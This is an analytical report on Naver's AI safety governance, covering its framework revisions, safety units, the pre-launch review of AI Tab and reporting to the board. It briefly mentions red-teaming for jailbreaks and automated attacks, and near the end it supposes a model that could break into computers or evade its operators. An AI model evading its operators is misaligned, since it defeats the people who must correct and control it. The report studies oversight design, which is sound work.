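The other reading is that Naver dropped the duty. The old table had "do not deploy" in one cell and "withhold" in another, so the lack of similar wording now may be deliberate. A failed check could also lead to something milder than a delay, such as a warning to users, a restricted feature or a promise to fix the problem after launch. Naver may have followed the approach of the AI Basic Act, since the duties that Chambers lists concern how a company manages high-impact AI and do not include keeping it off the market.

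Naver probably still expects staff to delay a service that fails its checks, as most companies would, but it seems to have dropped the outright refusal to deploy. Under a standards test, developers can fix a service and try again, which is how the 2024 matrix treated the general assistant. Such a test does not cover the molecule designer, because the objection is to offering that tool at all.

The practical loss may be small, because the refusal was vague and Naver treated it as theoretical. But the refusal was a public commitment that outsiders could have held Naver to. If Naver had launched the molecule designer in 2025, anyone could have pointed to the cell that ruled it out. If it launched the same tool in 2027 with a few safety measures, critics would have to show that the tool had failed standards that ASF 2.0 does not contain.

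## The units that assess risk, from the Future AI Center to the AI Safety Center

Naver set up the Future AI Center on 1 January 2024, five months before it published ASF 2024. The centre reported directly to the chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon. Ha Jung-woo led it and also ran the AI Innovation Center at Naver Cloud. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*, the centre's job was to advance Naver's AI technology and make it safer. Its staff would research safety techniques, write AI ethics policies, and work on developing HyperCLOVA X and managing its risks.

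### A research unit with a safety role

In August 2024 Naver called the centre "dedicated to AI safety research", but SEMICON Korea's *Jung-Woo Ha*, a speaker profile, describes Ha's work there and at Naver Cloud as long-term AI research and strategy for the "global AI ecosystem". The profile is probably closer to the truth. Ha, a computer scientist, had previously led Naver's AI Lab, which is part of the centre. The lab's research on subjects such as world models is not mainly about safety.

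The centre's size is also unclear. The Asia Business Daily mentions about 100 people, but the sentence could refer either to the centre or to a team that Ha led on AI strategy. Even if all 100 worked at the centre, the figure doesn't show how many worked on safety.

### Discussing a risk and deciding on it

ASF 2024 gives the centre a narrower role than the press report did. In the English version, the centre brings teams together to discuss risks "at the field level". The Korean original describes the centre itself as a discussion body for working-level staff, rather than executives, from various departments.

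Organising a discussion is different from being responsible for a verdict. Suppose researchers find that a new model fully answers one in fifty dangerous chemistry questions. The product team thinks a filter will catch those answers, and the lawyers want to delay the launch. If the centre's job is only to organise the discussion, it is finished once everyone has spoken. But someone at the centre has to write down "safe" or "unsafe", give reasons, and answer for the decision if it is wrong when the centre is responsible for the verdict.

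Requiring a signed verdict matters most when people disagree or nobody objects loudly, because the company cannot launch until someone signs. If only a discussion is required, the company can launch afterwards unless someone more senior steps in.

ASF 2024 does not make any unit responsible for a verdict at this first stage, and Naver does not specify who rates a system's need for guardrails. It could have been the centre or the system's own developers.

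In practice, the centre may have had more influence than this. Ha reported to Choi, the chief executive, and could presumably have raised a serious concern directly without waiting for the risk management working group. But that influence would have come from Ha's position, and ASF 2024 gave a successor no formal power in its place.

### What happened after Ha left

Ha was still head of the centre in December 2024, when Naver (2024) quoted him in a press release about a United Nations event in Geneva. On 15 June 2025 South Korea's presidential office appointed him to a new post in charge of AI policy. 비즈한국's *Naver Cloud Center Head Ha Jung-woo Appointed as Senior Presidential Secretary* translates his title as "Senior Presidential Secretary for AI Future", while the US-Asia Technology Management Center's *Toward Asia's AI Capital* (2025), a Stanford University event notice, uses "Senior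 Secretary to the President for AI & Future Planning".

It is not clear who took over the Future AI Center. Naver does not seem to have closed it straight away, because ZDNet Korea's 2026 article on how the group splits its AI work still refers to it by name. But the centre no longer has a role in the safety process, and neither ASF 2.0 nor Naver's AI safety page mentions it. The framework documents do not show whether Naver moved the centre's safety staff to the new AI Safety Center or left them where they were and hired other people.

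About nine months passed between Ha's departure and the creation of the AI Safety Center. In that time, about three quarterly reviews for loss of control would have come due under the ASF 2024 schedule, and Naver released new HyperCLOVA X models in December 2025. Another manager may have kept the discussions going. If nobody did, Naver released those models without the first stage of the chain in place.

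### The AI Safety Center

Naver set up the AI Safety Center in March 2026 under its new CRO, Yoo Bong-seok. In January, The Asia Business Daily's *NAVER Appoints Three New C-Level Leaders to "Enhance AI Competitiveness"* reported that Yoo, then head of the Policy/RM (risk management) Division, would become CRO on 1 February. Digital Today described the job as overseeing company-wide policy and the risk management system.

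Under ASF 2.0, the AI Safety Center guides and trains the teams that build and run AI services, and brings together the views of different departments. It also works with service teams in CHEC 2.0, the internal consultation on new services. A unit that works only on safety has therefore taken over the convening role of the Future AI Center.

The centre's remit probably includes Naver Cloud, which builds HyperCLOVA X, because ASF 2.0 describes the CRO's organisation as belonging to "Team NAVER". The table of responsibilities assigns model development to "Service Operations Teams", which must follow the centre's guidance. These teams presumably include Naver Cloud's model developers.

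ASF 2.0 doesn't name the head of the centre or give the centre's size or its staff's backgrounds. 박 gives Song Dae-seop's title as AI safety policy leader, which could mean the head of the centre or of one team within it.

The centre's staffing and computing budget would show what it can do. Five lawyers, for example, could write guidance and run training courses, but they would have to rely on Naver Cloud to test a model and explain the results. Twenty engineers with their own computing budget could run the tests themselves and notice if the developers had chosen easy ones.

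Naver also doesn't specify who carries out the safety evaluations. It writes that "we" conduct them and that "we" determine whether a service meets its standards. Service teams implement the framework under the centre's guidance, so they most likely assess their own services first, with the centre helping or checking. If so, the centre could still be advising on decisions that others make.

### Can the centre be both independent and supportive?

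Naver writes that the centre "maintains its independence while supporting" safety management and training. These aims can conflict. If the centre's staff advise a team on designing a filter and later judge whether it is good enough, they are partly judging their own advice. They also have to keep working with that team, which makes it harder to reject its product a week before launch.

There is still a good argument for combining them, because advisers who join a project early can change its design while that is still easy. An examiner who arrives at the end may only be able to approve the product or delay it. Naver's staff took this view before the centre existed. At the Geneva event, Park Woo Chul, a lawyer on the company's Policy and RM Agenda team, presented the original CHEC process. Naver contrasted the process with "unilateral inspections", and Park argued that ethics principles can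 become "mere platitudes" without an understanding of how staff develop services.

Park is right about advice, but it doesn't follow that the advisers should also give the verdict. Banks often separate the two jobs. Their risk departments advise and challenge the business, and internal auditors who had no part in that work check it later. ASF 2.0 has no such auditor. The layer above the CRO's organisation is the board, whose members can't be expected to rerun a model's safety tests.

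The centre is independent in one respect, because it belongs to the CRO's organisation and not to a product division. ASF 2.0 doesn't mention other protections, such as a separate budget, the right to test any model without its developers' permission, or a record of failed evaluations that product managers can't change. It also doesn't say whether the centre's head can go to the board if the CRO disagrees.

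Naver could reduce the conflict fairly easily by having one group in the centre advise a service team and another evaluate the result. A centre with only a few staff would struggle to do this.

### Two reporting lines

The Future AI Center had better access to power than the AI Safety Center. Its head, Ha, reported directly to Choi, the chief executive, and a chief executive can normally delay a product. Ha also understood the technology, so developers would have found it hard to dismiss his warnings as ignorant.

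Ha was also responsible for promoting that technology, which was the weakness of the arrangement. A delay to HyperCLOVA X would have set back the AI strategy he was leading, and his reputation also rested on it. When he joined the government, AI Matters' *South Korea Appoints Naver's Ha Jung-woo as First AI Policy Chief* quoted a senior presidential aide calling him "a pioneering figure advocating for Sovereign AI", the idea that countries should have their own AI models. The arrangement depended on one person objecting to his own programme, though this doesn't mean that Ha ignored safety.

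The AI Safety Center largely removes that conflict, since Yoo's job is not to build or sell models. But the centre is probably a step further from the chief executive, so a concern may have to pass through Yoo before it reaches Choi.

Yoo's other duties could also affect which risks the centre looks for. An officer in charge of company policy and risk management has good reason to focus on regulators, complaints and lawsuits. This focus is useful for a company with tens of millions of users, but it gives less reason to test for dangers that no law covers and no customer has reported, such as loss of control. The contents of ASF 2.0 are consistent with this focus, though Naver's shift towards services could explain them equally well.

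On balance, the new arrangement is better for reviewing consumer services. It is better for assessing severe risks from models only if the center has its own technical staff or can order tests from a group that does.

### Researchers, red-teamers and lawyers

People outside both centres do much of the practical work. Naver had an internal red team by 2024, as The Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs* reported. The team tried to provoke HyperCLOVA X into giving biased, false or irrelevant answers. Naver said the team also filtered outputs and cleaned data, so it helped to fix models as well as test them. Naver didn't say which unit the team belonged to. It may have been part of Naver Cloud, whose researchers describe red-teaming in their 2025 report on HyperCLOVA X THINK.

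The lawyers and policy staff on Park's team turned the ethics principles into questions that a service manager could use, while the researchers measured how a model behaved. Yoo headed the Policy/RM Division before becoming CRO, so the AI Safety Center may have grown more out of the company's legal and policy side than its research side, though Naver could still have staffed it with researchers.

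In April 2024 people outside the company also tested Korean models, at a public red-teaming challenge. In the English version of ASF 2024, Naver writes that "we held" the event, but the Korean describes it as a joint effort with government agencies and other AI companies. Naver's *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge 2024* (2024) calls Naver the principal partner. The event lasted two days, but participants attacked the models only on the first, and the second was a conference. They looked for seven kinds of problem:

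- human rights violations
- disinformation
- inconsistent answers
- help with cyberattacks
- bias and discrimination
- illegal content
- jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules

Naver's researchers also had the three Korean datasets named in ASF 2024. SQuARe contains sensitive questions with acceptable and unacceptable answers, and KoSBi contains sentences labelled as safe or unsafe towards social groups. KoBBQ adapts an American test of bias to Korean society. In a test of this kind, a model might be given a text in which an old man and a young man apply for a job, along with the question of which one is bad with computers. The right answer is that the text doesn't contain enough information to tell, and a model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype.

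### What Naver uses now

ASF 2.0 does not mention the three datasets or red-teaming. Naver's researchers may still use both, but the company now describes its testing separately for each service. Edaily gave search, shopping and weather as examples. The 110 risk items and 10,000 checks reported in September 2026 are part of this system.

Ten thousand checks come to about 91 per risk if Naver spread them evenly. If each check is an independent attempt to make a service fail, 91 checks have a 99% chance of catching a failure that occurs one time in twenty (1 − 0.95⁹¹), but under a 9% chance of catching one that occurs one time in a thousand (1 − 0.999⁹¹). A search service with millions of users would produce the rarer failure many times a day. Naver may have concentrated its checks on the worst risks, which would be sensible, but dividing them among several services would leave fewer for each.

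Automated attacks could help, because a program can try far more prompts than a person can. In July 2026, Shin reported in *Naver's AI Safety Research Selected for ICML Spotlight* that researchers from Naver and the university KAIST had developed a method of finding weaknesses in language models that increased the range of attack types sevenfold. ICML is a leading machine-learning conference. Variety matters because an automated attacker often finds one trick that works and keeps repeating it, and so misses other weaknesses. The work shows that Naver has access to researchers who can do serious technical safety work. It would be more reassuring to know that the AI Safety Center can have them test a HyperCLOVA X model before release.

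## How individual services are reviewed before launch

Naver's teams take new AI services through CHEC, the internal consultation the company has run since 2022. The original process dealt with ethics, and CHEC 2.0, which Naver developed alongside ASF 2.0, also covers safety.

### The consultation of 2022

Naver described the original process at the UN office in Geneva on 5 December 2024. The consultation starts during planning and development, so a team hears about likely social concerns before it finishes the product.

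Suppose a team wants to summarise restaurant reviews. With a checklist, it might tick "no unfair treatment" because the summaries never mention anyone's race or sex. In a discussion, an adviser might ask what happens to a new restaurant with four reviews, one of them malicious. The team could then decide to show the number of reviews beside each summary, a change that is easy to make at the design stage.

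The Geneva account does not specify who has to request a consultation, what the team submits or who writes the reply. Park Woo Chul's policy team probably gave at least some of the advice, since Park presented the process.

The advice was probably not binding. Naver called CHEC an "AI Ethics Advisory Process", which suggests that a service manager could launch against the advice. Few managers would lightly ignore a warning from the company's own lawyers, but Naver's account doesn't describe a way for the adviser to escalate the objection if a manager did.

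Park also credited the Seoul National University AI Policy Initiative (SAPI), among others, with helping Naver make its principles usable in practice. Since 2022, SAPI has worked with the Universal Rights Group, a human rights think tank, on annual reports about human rights and new technologies. It presented the 2024 report, on practical guidelines for workplaces, at the Geneva event. SAPI's director, Lim Yong, praised the event for offering "actionable strategies". SAPI's research makes it a suitable adviser, but its support is not independent evidence that CHEC changed any service, because it had worked with Naver on the principles and co-hosted the event.

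### What CHEC 2.0 added

According to ASF 2.0, the consultation now also covers the safety of AI models and services and what users are told about AI-generated content. Naver promises an easily recognisable notice if people could mistake AI output for something real and come to harm. This is one of the few commitments in the framework that an outsider can check, in this case by using the service.

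CHEC 2.0 also continues after launch, and Naver uses it to track how all its services use AI. The tracking may be the most valuable change, because a consultation that depends on teams asking for advice will miss those that don't. With a complete record, the AI Safety Center could notice if, for example, the weather service had added a chatbot without a review. But ASF 2.0 does not say whether a team must register a service before launching it.

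Service teams must follow the centre's guidance when they apply the framework, so it has more force than the old advice did. But the guidance covers how to carry out a review, and Naver does not say that a team must accept the centre's opinion if they disagree about whether a particular service is ready.

### From planning to operation

AI Tab, Naver's AI search and agent service, shows how the steps work together. It connects answers to shopping, place searches and bookings, according to 서울신문's *내일 8명 예약 가능한 종로 식당 추천해줘* (2026), which reported the full launch on 26 June. *If You Don't Know, Just Ask* (Lee, 2026) describes someone planning a company dinner who wants a restaurant with good parking and a free table. AI Tab searches for candidates, checks reviews for parking and the booking system for a table that evening, then shows cards for booking and directions.

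Naver's announcement of ASF 2.0 did not include AI Tab's risk grade, so the details below are an illustration of how a review could go:

1. The team starts from the risk taxonomy and adds risks specific to the service. A booking card with the wrong date, for example, could cost the user a deposit and the restaurant a table.
2. The team uses the impact assessment matrix to grade the service. AI Tab would probably belong to the general domain with a broad scope, which means a "notable" risk and safety measures in advance.
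3. The team chooses the measures. It might make AI Tab repeat the date and the number of guests before the user confirms.
4. A safety evaluation checks whether the service works as intended and whether it produces harmful or inaccurate output. Naver then decides whether the service meets its standards.
5. After launch, Naver continues to evaluate the service and collects complaints and suggestions from users. Any new kind of risk goes back into the taxonomy for later reviews.

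The fourth step has to cover the whole service, because AI Tab divides its work among several small models that specialise in stages such as sorting the question, summarising the context, calling tools and writing the answer. If each of four models were right 98% of the time when tested separately, and their errors were independent, about 8% of requests would still contain an error (1 − 0.98⁴).

### What is known about the AI Tab review

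Lee and 박 both reported in July that Naver had used CHEC 2.0 to check AI Tab's safety at every stage from design to launch. Neither article names a test, a problem the review found, or a change the team made because of it.

The dates also make it hard to take "from design" literally. *네이버 'AI탭', 흥행가도···이용자 1000만명 돌파* (유, 2026) reports that AI Tab's beta version opened to members of Naver's paid subscription programme on 27 April. The AI Safety Center was less than two months old then, and Naver did not publish ASF 2.0 until July. Work on AI Tab, which has its own specially trained model, almost certainly began before March. Naver may have done the early checks under the original CHEC or a draft of the new one, which would be reasonable. But Naver probably set up the centre after the team had settled much of the design.

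It is also unclear which launch the review came before. The beta attracted 3 million users in its first month, so if the review ended only in June, many people used AI Tab before Naver had finished checking it. A beta is a good way to find faults that testers miss, and Naver could have withdrawn it at any time, but 3 million people is a large group for a trial. By 15 July the service had more than 10 million users.

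Naver has been more open about the engineering. At a technical event on 2 July, its staff described several changes that should make AI Tab safer, although Lee's report does not connect them to CHEC 2.0. Naver Cloud trained a new model for the service, using more than twice as much computing for reinforcement learning as it had for the existing HyperCLOVA X. Part of this training used a method called Clarify RL, in which the model, when it could not answer a question, received a reward only if it asked a follow-up question. If someone asks for directions to "the Kim clinic", the model should therefore ask which one instead of guessing.

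Naver reported that the rate of hallucination, in which a model gives plausible but false answers, fell by up to 30 percentage points from the previous model. That is a big improvement, but it is the best case, and it does not show how many false answers remain. The rate could have fallen from 35% to 5% or from 60% to 30%, and only the first would leave a fairly reliable service. Follow-up questions help mainly when the user has been vague, and do little when the question is clear but the source is wrong, such as an old blog post praising a car park that has since closed.

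The other figures from the event measure how useful the model is. With the average of comparable global models set at 100, Naver's model scored 108 for service quality, 104 for basic skills such as following instructions and 97 for specialised skills such as doctoral-level science. Naver also said it would have been difficult to offer AI Tab nationwide without confidence in its quality, cost and ability to handle the traffic. Quality presumably includes accuracy, but none of these conditions is specifically about harm.

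One speaker, Yoon Sang-doo, by then headed the Future AI Center and talked about image search.

AI Tab has also kept changing since the review. In July, Naver planned to add property services in August and, later in the year, a health agent that would draw on sources such as academic papers. Both additions increase the risk. A false statement about the debts on a flat could cost a tenant their savings, and the health agent could move part of AI Tab into the special domain, which has stricter requirements.

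Naver has promised to keep checking AI Tab through CHEC 2.0, but it does not specify which changes require a new review. A simple rule would be to repeat the review whenever a service enters a new field or gains a new power, such as spending the user's money.

### The 110 risks and the 10,000 checks

정 reported the publication of the AI Safety Progress Report on 16 September 2026. Edaily's headline that day gave two figures, 110 risks and 10,000 checks, which are hard to interpret.

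The second figure is counted in 건, a general Korean counter for cases or items, which could refer to test questions, answers or separate checks on several services. For example, a team that asked 2,000 questions five times each would collect 10,000 answers but cover only 2,000 situations. Similarly, the 110 risks could be one list for the whole company or the total of several lists for different services.

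Both totals measure how much work Naver did. To judge its decisions, readers would also need to know what counted as a pass, how many checks failed and what the teams did about the failures. If 1% of the checks failed, there would be 100 failures. Naver could reasonably launch and correct them later if they were all wrong opening hours, but it should delay the launch if they were wrong doses of medicine. The Progress Report may contain these details, but the totals alone don't show whether Naver has ever delayed a service.

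If 10,000 independent checks on one service produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, the upper limit at 95% confidence (three divided by the number of checks). This estimate assumes that the checks resembled the questions people really ask, which is difficult to arrange for a new product.

The 10,000 checks are decent evidence that Naver tests its services on a meaningful scale, but they do little to show that the results affect launches. One example of a failed check that led Naver to remove a feature or postpone a release would be more informative than either total.

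### What a review of services can miss

Suppose Naver Cloud trains a model that turns out to be good at breaking into computers. AI Tab gives the model tools for searching and booking, so its reviewers could fairly rate the danger as low, and the shopping agent's reviewers would do the same. Each review would be right about its own service, but nobody would have checked what the model could do with access to a command line. Naver Cloud might then sell the model to a customer who gives it that access.

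Naver lists model safety among the improvements in CHEC 2.0, and 정 described ASF 2.0 as covering the performance and risk level of models as well as the protection of users. The AI Safety Center could therefore test a new model once and give the results to every team that uses it. But the written process starts with a service and the matrix grades only services, so the model itself would be tested only if someone decided that it was needed.

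Reviewing services separately can also miss faults they share. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 5,000 attempts, and the teams behind ten services built on it each run 500 relevant checks. Each team has less than a 10% chance of seeing the fault (1 − 0.9998⁵⁰⁰), but the chance that at least one of them sees it is about 63% (1 − 0.9998⁵⁰⁰⁰). The other teams benefit only if a team that finds the fault tells them.

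Naver's plan to add new risks to the taxonomy should help with this, since later reviewers would know to look for the problem. But it would not repair the model. The developers at Naver Cloud would have to do that, and ASF 2.0 does not describe how they would learn of the problem. A team in a hurry could instead add a filter to its own service and launch on time, leaving the same fault in the other nine services.

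## How findings reach executives and the board

When several services share a fault, or a service team disagrees with its safety advisers, the matter goes up to be settled. Under both versions of the framework, it goes first to managers, including the risk management working group, and then to the board of directors.

### The chain in 2024 and in 2026

The English copy of Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) gives the working group the single task of determining which issues "to raise to the board". In Naver's Korean original, the group judges which matters to report (보고할 사항).

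Naver's directors vote on agenda items that need their approval and only hear reports on others. Naver uses the Korean word for these reports here, which may be significant. If Naver meant it in that sense, the group could tell the board about a dangerous model without asking for a decision. The Korean text does name the board, or its Risk Management Committee, as the final decision-making body, and directors who dislike a report can presumably call for a vote, but they would have to initiate it.

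| | ASF 2024 | ASF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Future AI Center brings departments together to discuss risks | Service teams apply the framework under the AI Safety Center's guidance |
| Management | Working group chooses what to report to the board | CRO, with the working group and the AI Safety Center |
| Board | Board or Risk Management Committee makes the final decision | Board or Risk Management Committee oversees and makes the final decision |
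| Chief executive | No stated role | No stated role |
| Internal audit | No stated role | No stated role |

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) keeps the working group but no longer explains what it does. The group appears in brackets after the CRO's title, just as the Risk Management Committee appears in brackets after the board. This suggests that the CRO works through the group as the board works through its committee, and the CRO may well chair the group. But the framework's description of this layer covers only the AI Safety Center, so it is unclear whether the group still chooses what the board hears or whether the CRO or the Center now does.

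The board's role has broadened, at least on paper. In 2024 it decided on the issues that the group raised. It now makes the final decision on all AI safety matters that ASF 2.0 covers, and its layer has "oversight" in the title. Oversight should mean that directors ask for information instead of waiting for it, but Naver doesn't say how they would do this.

### The working group

The working group is older than the AI framework. Naver's *Integrated Report 2023* (2024) describes it as a company-wide body for complicated risks that no single department can judge or handle. Its members are the managers responsible for particular types of risk. A chart in the same report lists service operations, information security and a technology committee among the participants. An office called RM Support does the group's staff work.

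The description calls the group a standing body and allows emergency meetings, but it does not name a chair or set a regular timetable. A separate compliance working group meets every month to deal with legal and strategic risks.

The working group deals mostly with running Naver's services. It has a subgroup for outages, user complaints, and service launches and changes. Specialist departments support it on privacy, security, law, compliance, finance and management support, which includes personnel and public relations. The report doesn't list AI safety among these areas, but it mainly covers 2023, so Naver may have added it since. The company's risk management goals for 2024 were to prepare for outside regulation, expand the capacity of core services in case of disasters, and keep services available.

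A risk can reach the group through Naver's pre-launch checks, through a request from a specialist department, or when staff are helping a service team. The group takes up the more complex risks. This is a sensible use of senior managers' time, but a simple risk can be more dangerous than a complex one. If a general assistant explained how to make a nerve agent, one team could add a filter and close the case. A dispute between the privacy and legal departments over a shopping loyalty scheme might be much more complex and much less dangerous.

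Emergency meetings have a similar limitation. The group calls one when a serious risk has materialised, to stop the problem spreading and limit inconvenience to users. That works well when a search engine goes down, but it's unclear whether the group would call a meeting if testers found a model to be dangerous before it had inconvenienced anyone.

Giving this group responsibility for AI risk still makes practical sense because it already sees problems found in launch checks, its members know the rest of the business, and it can meet at short notice. A new AI committee would have needed time to develop these advantages. But the group's procedures come from keeping a large website running, and Naver has not published a version adapted to AI.

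### The CRO and the chief executive

At Naver, the initials CRO refer to corporate responsibility, though many companies use them for a chief risk officer. Yoo Bong-seok's job as Naver's CRO also covers risk management.

Neither framework states whom the CRO reports to, but it is presumably Choi Soo-yeon, the chief executive. The CRO may also report to the board. In the 2023 risk structure, a general risk manager sits above RM Support and the compliance department and reports to the board on risks and the company's response. Yoo, the former head of the Policy/RM Division, may have held that position or supervised whoever did. If the CRO now has that position, Yoo can take a concern to the directors as well as to Choi.

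Choi, the chief executive, has no stated role in either framework but is probably involved in decisions about AI risk. In April 2024 Choi was a member of the board, which makes the final decision. Product managers and the CRO presumably both report to the chief executive, so a dispute about a launch would naturally reach Choi first. A chief executive can also delay a product the same day, without waiting for the board to meet.

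Suppose the AI Safety Center wants to delay a shopping agent, the product team wants to launch it, and Choi sides with the product team. If the working group still decides whether the board should hear about the disagreement, its members would be choosing whether to report their own chief executive's decision. They might do so without hesitation, especially if Choi encouraged it, but a rule requiring them to report such disputes would make it much easier.

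The 2023 structure lists the chief executive as a participant in the compliance working group but not in the risk management group. Managers may speak more freely without the chief executive present, but the group also lacks the chief executive's authority to settle disputes, so the important discussions may happen elsewhere.

### What the board might not hear

Some selection is unavoidable, because the Risk Management Committee would have little time for anything else if it had to examine each new AI feature at a company of Naver's size. In 2023, the committee dealt with 12 agenda items, covering every type of risk.

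Neither framework specifies which findings managers must pass upward or by when, and neither gives assessors the right to go to the board directly. A finding can therefore stop at the management level without anyone breaking a rule.

Even conscientious people can lose a lot of information this way. Suppose staff who find a serious problem pass it to the working group 80% of the time, and the group passes 80% of those problems to the board. The board then hears about 64% of serious problems (0.8 × 0.8). If assessors could go directly to the board, and did so for half of the problems that would otherwise not reach it, the figure would rise to 82% (0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5). These percentages are invented, and the real ones could be much better. But the directors can't estimate them, because they don't see what the group leaves out.

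The meeting schedule can also delay findings. The committee met six times in 2023. The full board met 12 times, but 55 days passed between its meetings on 6 September and 31 October. AI Tab went from beta to full launch in 60 days. A finding from the first week of such a beta could easily miss one meeting and reach the directors just before the launch, or after it. The board can hold extraordinary meetings, as it did once in 2023, but someone has to tell the directors that one is needed.

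A short rule would solve much of this. It could require managers to tell the board, within a fixed number of days, about every service in the highest grade of the impact assessment matrix and every launch to which the AI Safety Center had objected. Teams can learn to describe their products in ways that avoid fixed rules, and directors can end up with too much to read. Those are good reasons to keep the list short and let managers add to it, but not to go without one.

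### How Naver reports other risks

Naver already has firmer arrangements for other subjects. The integrated report describes several officers and departments that report to directors without going through the risk management working group.

| Subject | Who reports | To whom | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery and corruption | Anti-corruption manager | Chief executive and Risk Management Committee | At least once a year |
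| Legal compliance and fair trade | Compliance officer | Risk Management Committee | At least once a year |
| Breaches of the ethics code | Corporate ethics department | Chief executive and Audit Committee | Not stated |
| AI safety, ASF 2024 | Working group | Board or Risk Management Committee | Not stated |
| AI safety, ASF 2.0 | Not stated | Board or Risk Management Committee | Not stated |

Naver gave the anti-corruption manager and the compliance department a direct line to the committee even though they came under the head of policy and risk management, much as the AI Safety Center now comes under the CRO. In a July 2026 compliance message signed by Choi, Naver (2026) also stated that the compliance officer is guaranteed independent authority and status. The AI Safety Center has a weaker assurance, that it "maintains its independence" while supporting other teams.

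Some AI findings could go through the compliance route. If a hospital tool were about to launch without the risk management plan that the AI Basic Act requires, the AI Safety Center could tell the compliance officer, who could tell the committee. This route might not help, though, with a model that was dangerous but legal. For example, a model that had become good at evading its operators might not break any law until it used that ability.

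Naver also has an ethics helpline, which accepts anonymous reports from staff and outsiders. It received 21 reports in 2023, and Naver says it dealt with all of them. The helpline is for misconduct, such as bribery, abuse of position or leaks of confidential information. An assessor could use it to report a manager who had falsified a test result, but not to pursue an honest disagreement about whether a model is safe enough.

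### The Risk Management Committee

The Risk Management Committee is the highest decision-making body in Naver's company-wide risk system. It sets basic policy and strategy for managing risk, and reviews plans for dealing with serious risks, their progress and their results. These powers are broad enough to include AI.

In practice the committee listens much more than it votes. The figures below are for 2023, the year before Naver adopted the AI framework.

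| Body | Meetings | Votes | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | 12 | 26 | 21 |
| Audit Committee | 9 | 8 | 19 |
| Risk Management Committee | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| ESG Committee | 4 | 3 | 4 |

If AI findings followed the same pattern, most would reach the committee as reports. Directors could ask questions and criticise a plan, but management would not usually need their approval to carry on. This fits the Korean wording of ASF 2024, in which the working group chooses matters to report.

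The working group and the compliance department also act as the committee's support staff and supply outside directors with information. The group thus helps choose what directors see and helps answer their questions about it. Most boards depend on management for information to some extent, but this dependence makes the compliance department's separate reporting line more valuable and the lack of a similar line for AI safety more of a weakness.

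In April 2024, four of the full board's seven members were outside directors: an accounting professor, a former chief executive of a life insurance company, an investment manager and a law professor. None of their short biographies mentions work on AI. The chair, Byun Dae-gyu, was a non-executive director with a doctorate in control engineering. In 2023, outside directors attended an average of 90% of the Risk Management Committee's meetings, compared with 97% for the Audit Committee.

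The board has changed since 2024, so the biographies from that year are only a rough guide to its current expertise. Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, returned to lead the board in March 2025. In March 2026, Digital Today reported, shareholders appointed Kim Hee-cheol as an inside director and reappointed Kim Yi-bae, an outside director, to the Audit Committee.

Lee knows the technology well, but his view of the chair's role may not favour caution. When a shareholder asked how he would lead the board, he said his role was to "support and cheer on the management team to take bold challenges", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Return of CEO Lee Hae-jin*. He has also shown an interest in safety, having announced the coming framework in May 2024. But safety findings usually give a board reason to wait, and a chair who sees himself as management's supporter may be slower to press them.

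Park, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Corporate Governance 2026* that South Korean law does not generally require companies like Naver to have AI-specialist directors or a dedicated AI committee. But directors have a general duty to supervise risk and internal controls, and they can face liability if the company lacks adequate controls for AI risks or nobody oversees them properly. This potential liability gives Naver's directors a personal reason to ask what the working group is leaving out.

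Financial companies face stricter rules. Since 2024, they have had to divide responsibility for internal control and risk management among named executives, with the board's approval. If Naver voluntarily did the same for AI, it would have to say who is responsible when a finding doesn't reach the board.

Technical knowledge would help the committee, but its members could do useful work without it. They could ask which evaluations a service failed, who wanted to delay it and what changed before launch. A law professor can judge whether the answers are evasive. A director without technical knowledge would find it harder to notice that a test was too easy, or that nobody ran the right one. In ASF 2.0, Naver commits to seeking advice from independent experts in "key decision-making processes". Those experts could fill this gap if they advised the committee itself.

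### The directors' voting record

Naver's board can reject management's proposals. In February 2023 it rejected a proposal to grant stock options to executives. In April it sent back a plan to contribute assets to Wattpad, Naver's web fiction business, because the directors wanted to review some of the terms, and it approved the plan a month later. The board passed the other 24 proposals it voted on that year, one with changes to its wording.

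Both refusals were on financial matters, where the directors had plenty of experience, and came in votes, which forced them to take a position. An AI finding that reached them as a report would put much less pressure on them to take one.

Judging by their titles, none of the 26 votes was about AI. Naver launched CLOVA X, a chatbot based on HyperCLOVA X, in August 2023, and the full board's only vote that month was on a quarterly dividend. In September, Naver released a beta version of Cue:, an AI search service, and the board voted on a loan guarantee and a bond issue. Naver did not need a vote of the full board for either launch, though the directors may have heard about the products in some of the 21 reports.

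### AI on the committee's agenda

The committee's agenda since June 2024 would be the best public test of whether Naver uses the reporting chain. For comparison, at its fifth meeting of 2023 the committee heard about corruption risks, including the results of an internal review and the improvements needed. It received reports on company-wide risk management at the sixth meeting and at the first meeting of 2024. None of these items was specifically about AI, but they all predate the framework.

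There is no confirmed AI item, either a report or a vote, since June 2024, but the committee may still have discussed AI. Listed companies in South Korea normally give the dates and titles of committee items in their annual business reports, so the lists for 2024 and 2025 should show most of what happened. Any discussion of AI Tab would have been in 2026, and the report for that year will not come out until 2027.

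Naver's *Integrated Report 2024* lists the disclosure of its "AI safety governance framework and research outcomes" as an achievement. Publishing the reporting chain was worthwhile, but it doesn't show that any finding has reached executives or the board.

An item from mid-2024 about adopting the framework would show that directors knew about the policy. An item about a particular model, dated before its release, would be much stronger evidence that findings reach the board, because someone would have had to pass a finding up the whole chain in time to affect the release. A vote on such an item would be stronger still.

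If Naver had reported every quarterly loss-of-control review to the committee, there would be about eight items between June 2024 and July 2026. Finding only one or two could mean that the working group reported only the important results, or that most of the reviews did not take place. Finding none would be harder to explain, but not conclusive, because an item called "company-wide risk management" could include a few minutes on AI.

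### Three layers and three lines

The three layers of ASF 2.0 resemble the three lines model, a common way of organising risk control. Like many banks, ASF 2.0 separates risk advisers from internal auditors, and the board hears from the auditors directly.

| Three lines model | ASF 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Operating staff manage risks | Service teams apply the framework |
| Risk specialists advise and challenge | CRO, working group and AI Safety Center |
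| Internal auditors check the arrangements independently | No equivalent |
| Board oversees all three | Board oversees and makes the final decision |

Naver's first two layers match the three lines model well, but its third layer is the board. In the three lines model, the board is above the lines and relies on internal audit to learn whether the people below are reporting accurately. Under ASF 2.0, the directors have to rely on the people they supervise for this information.

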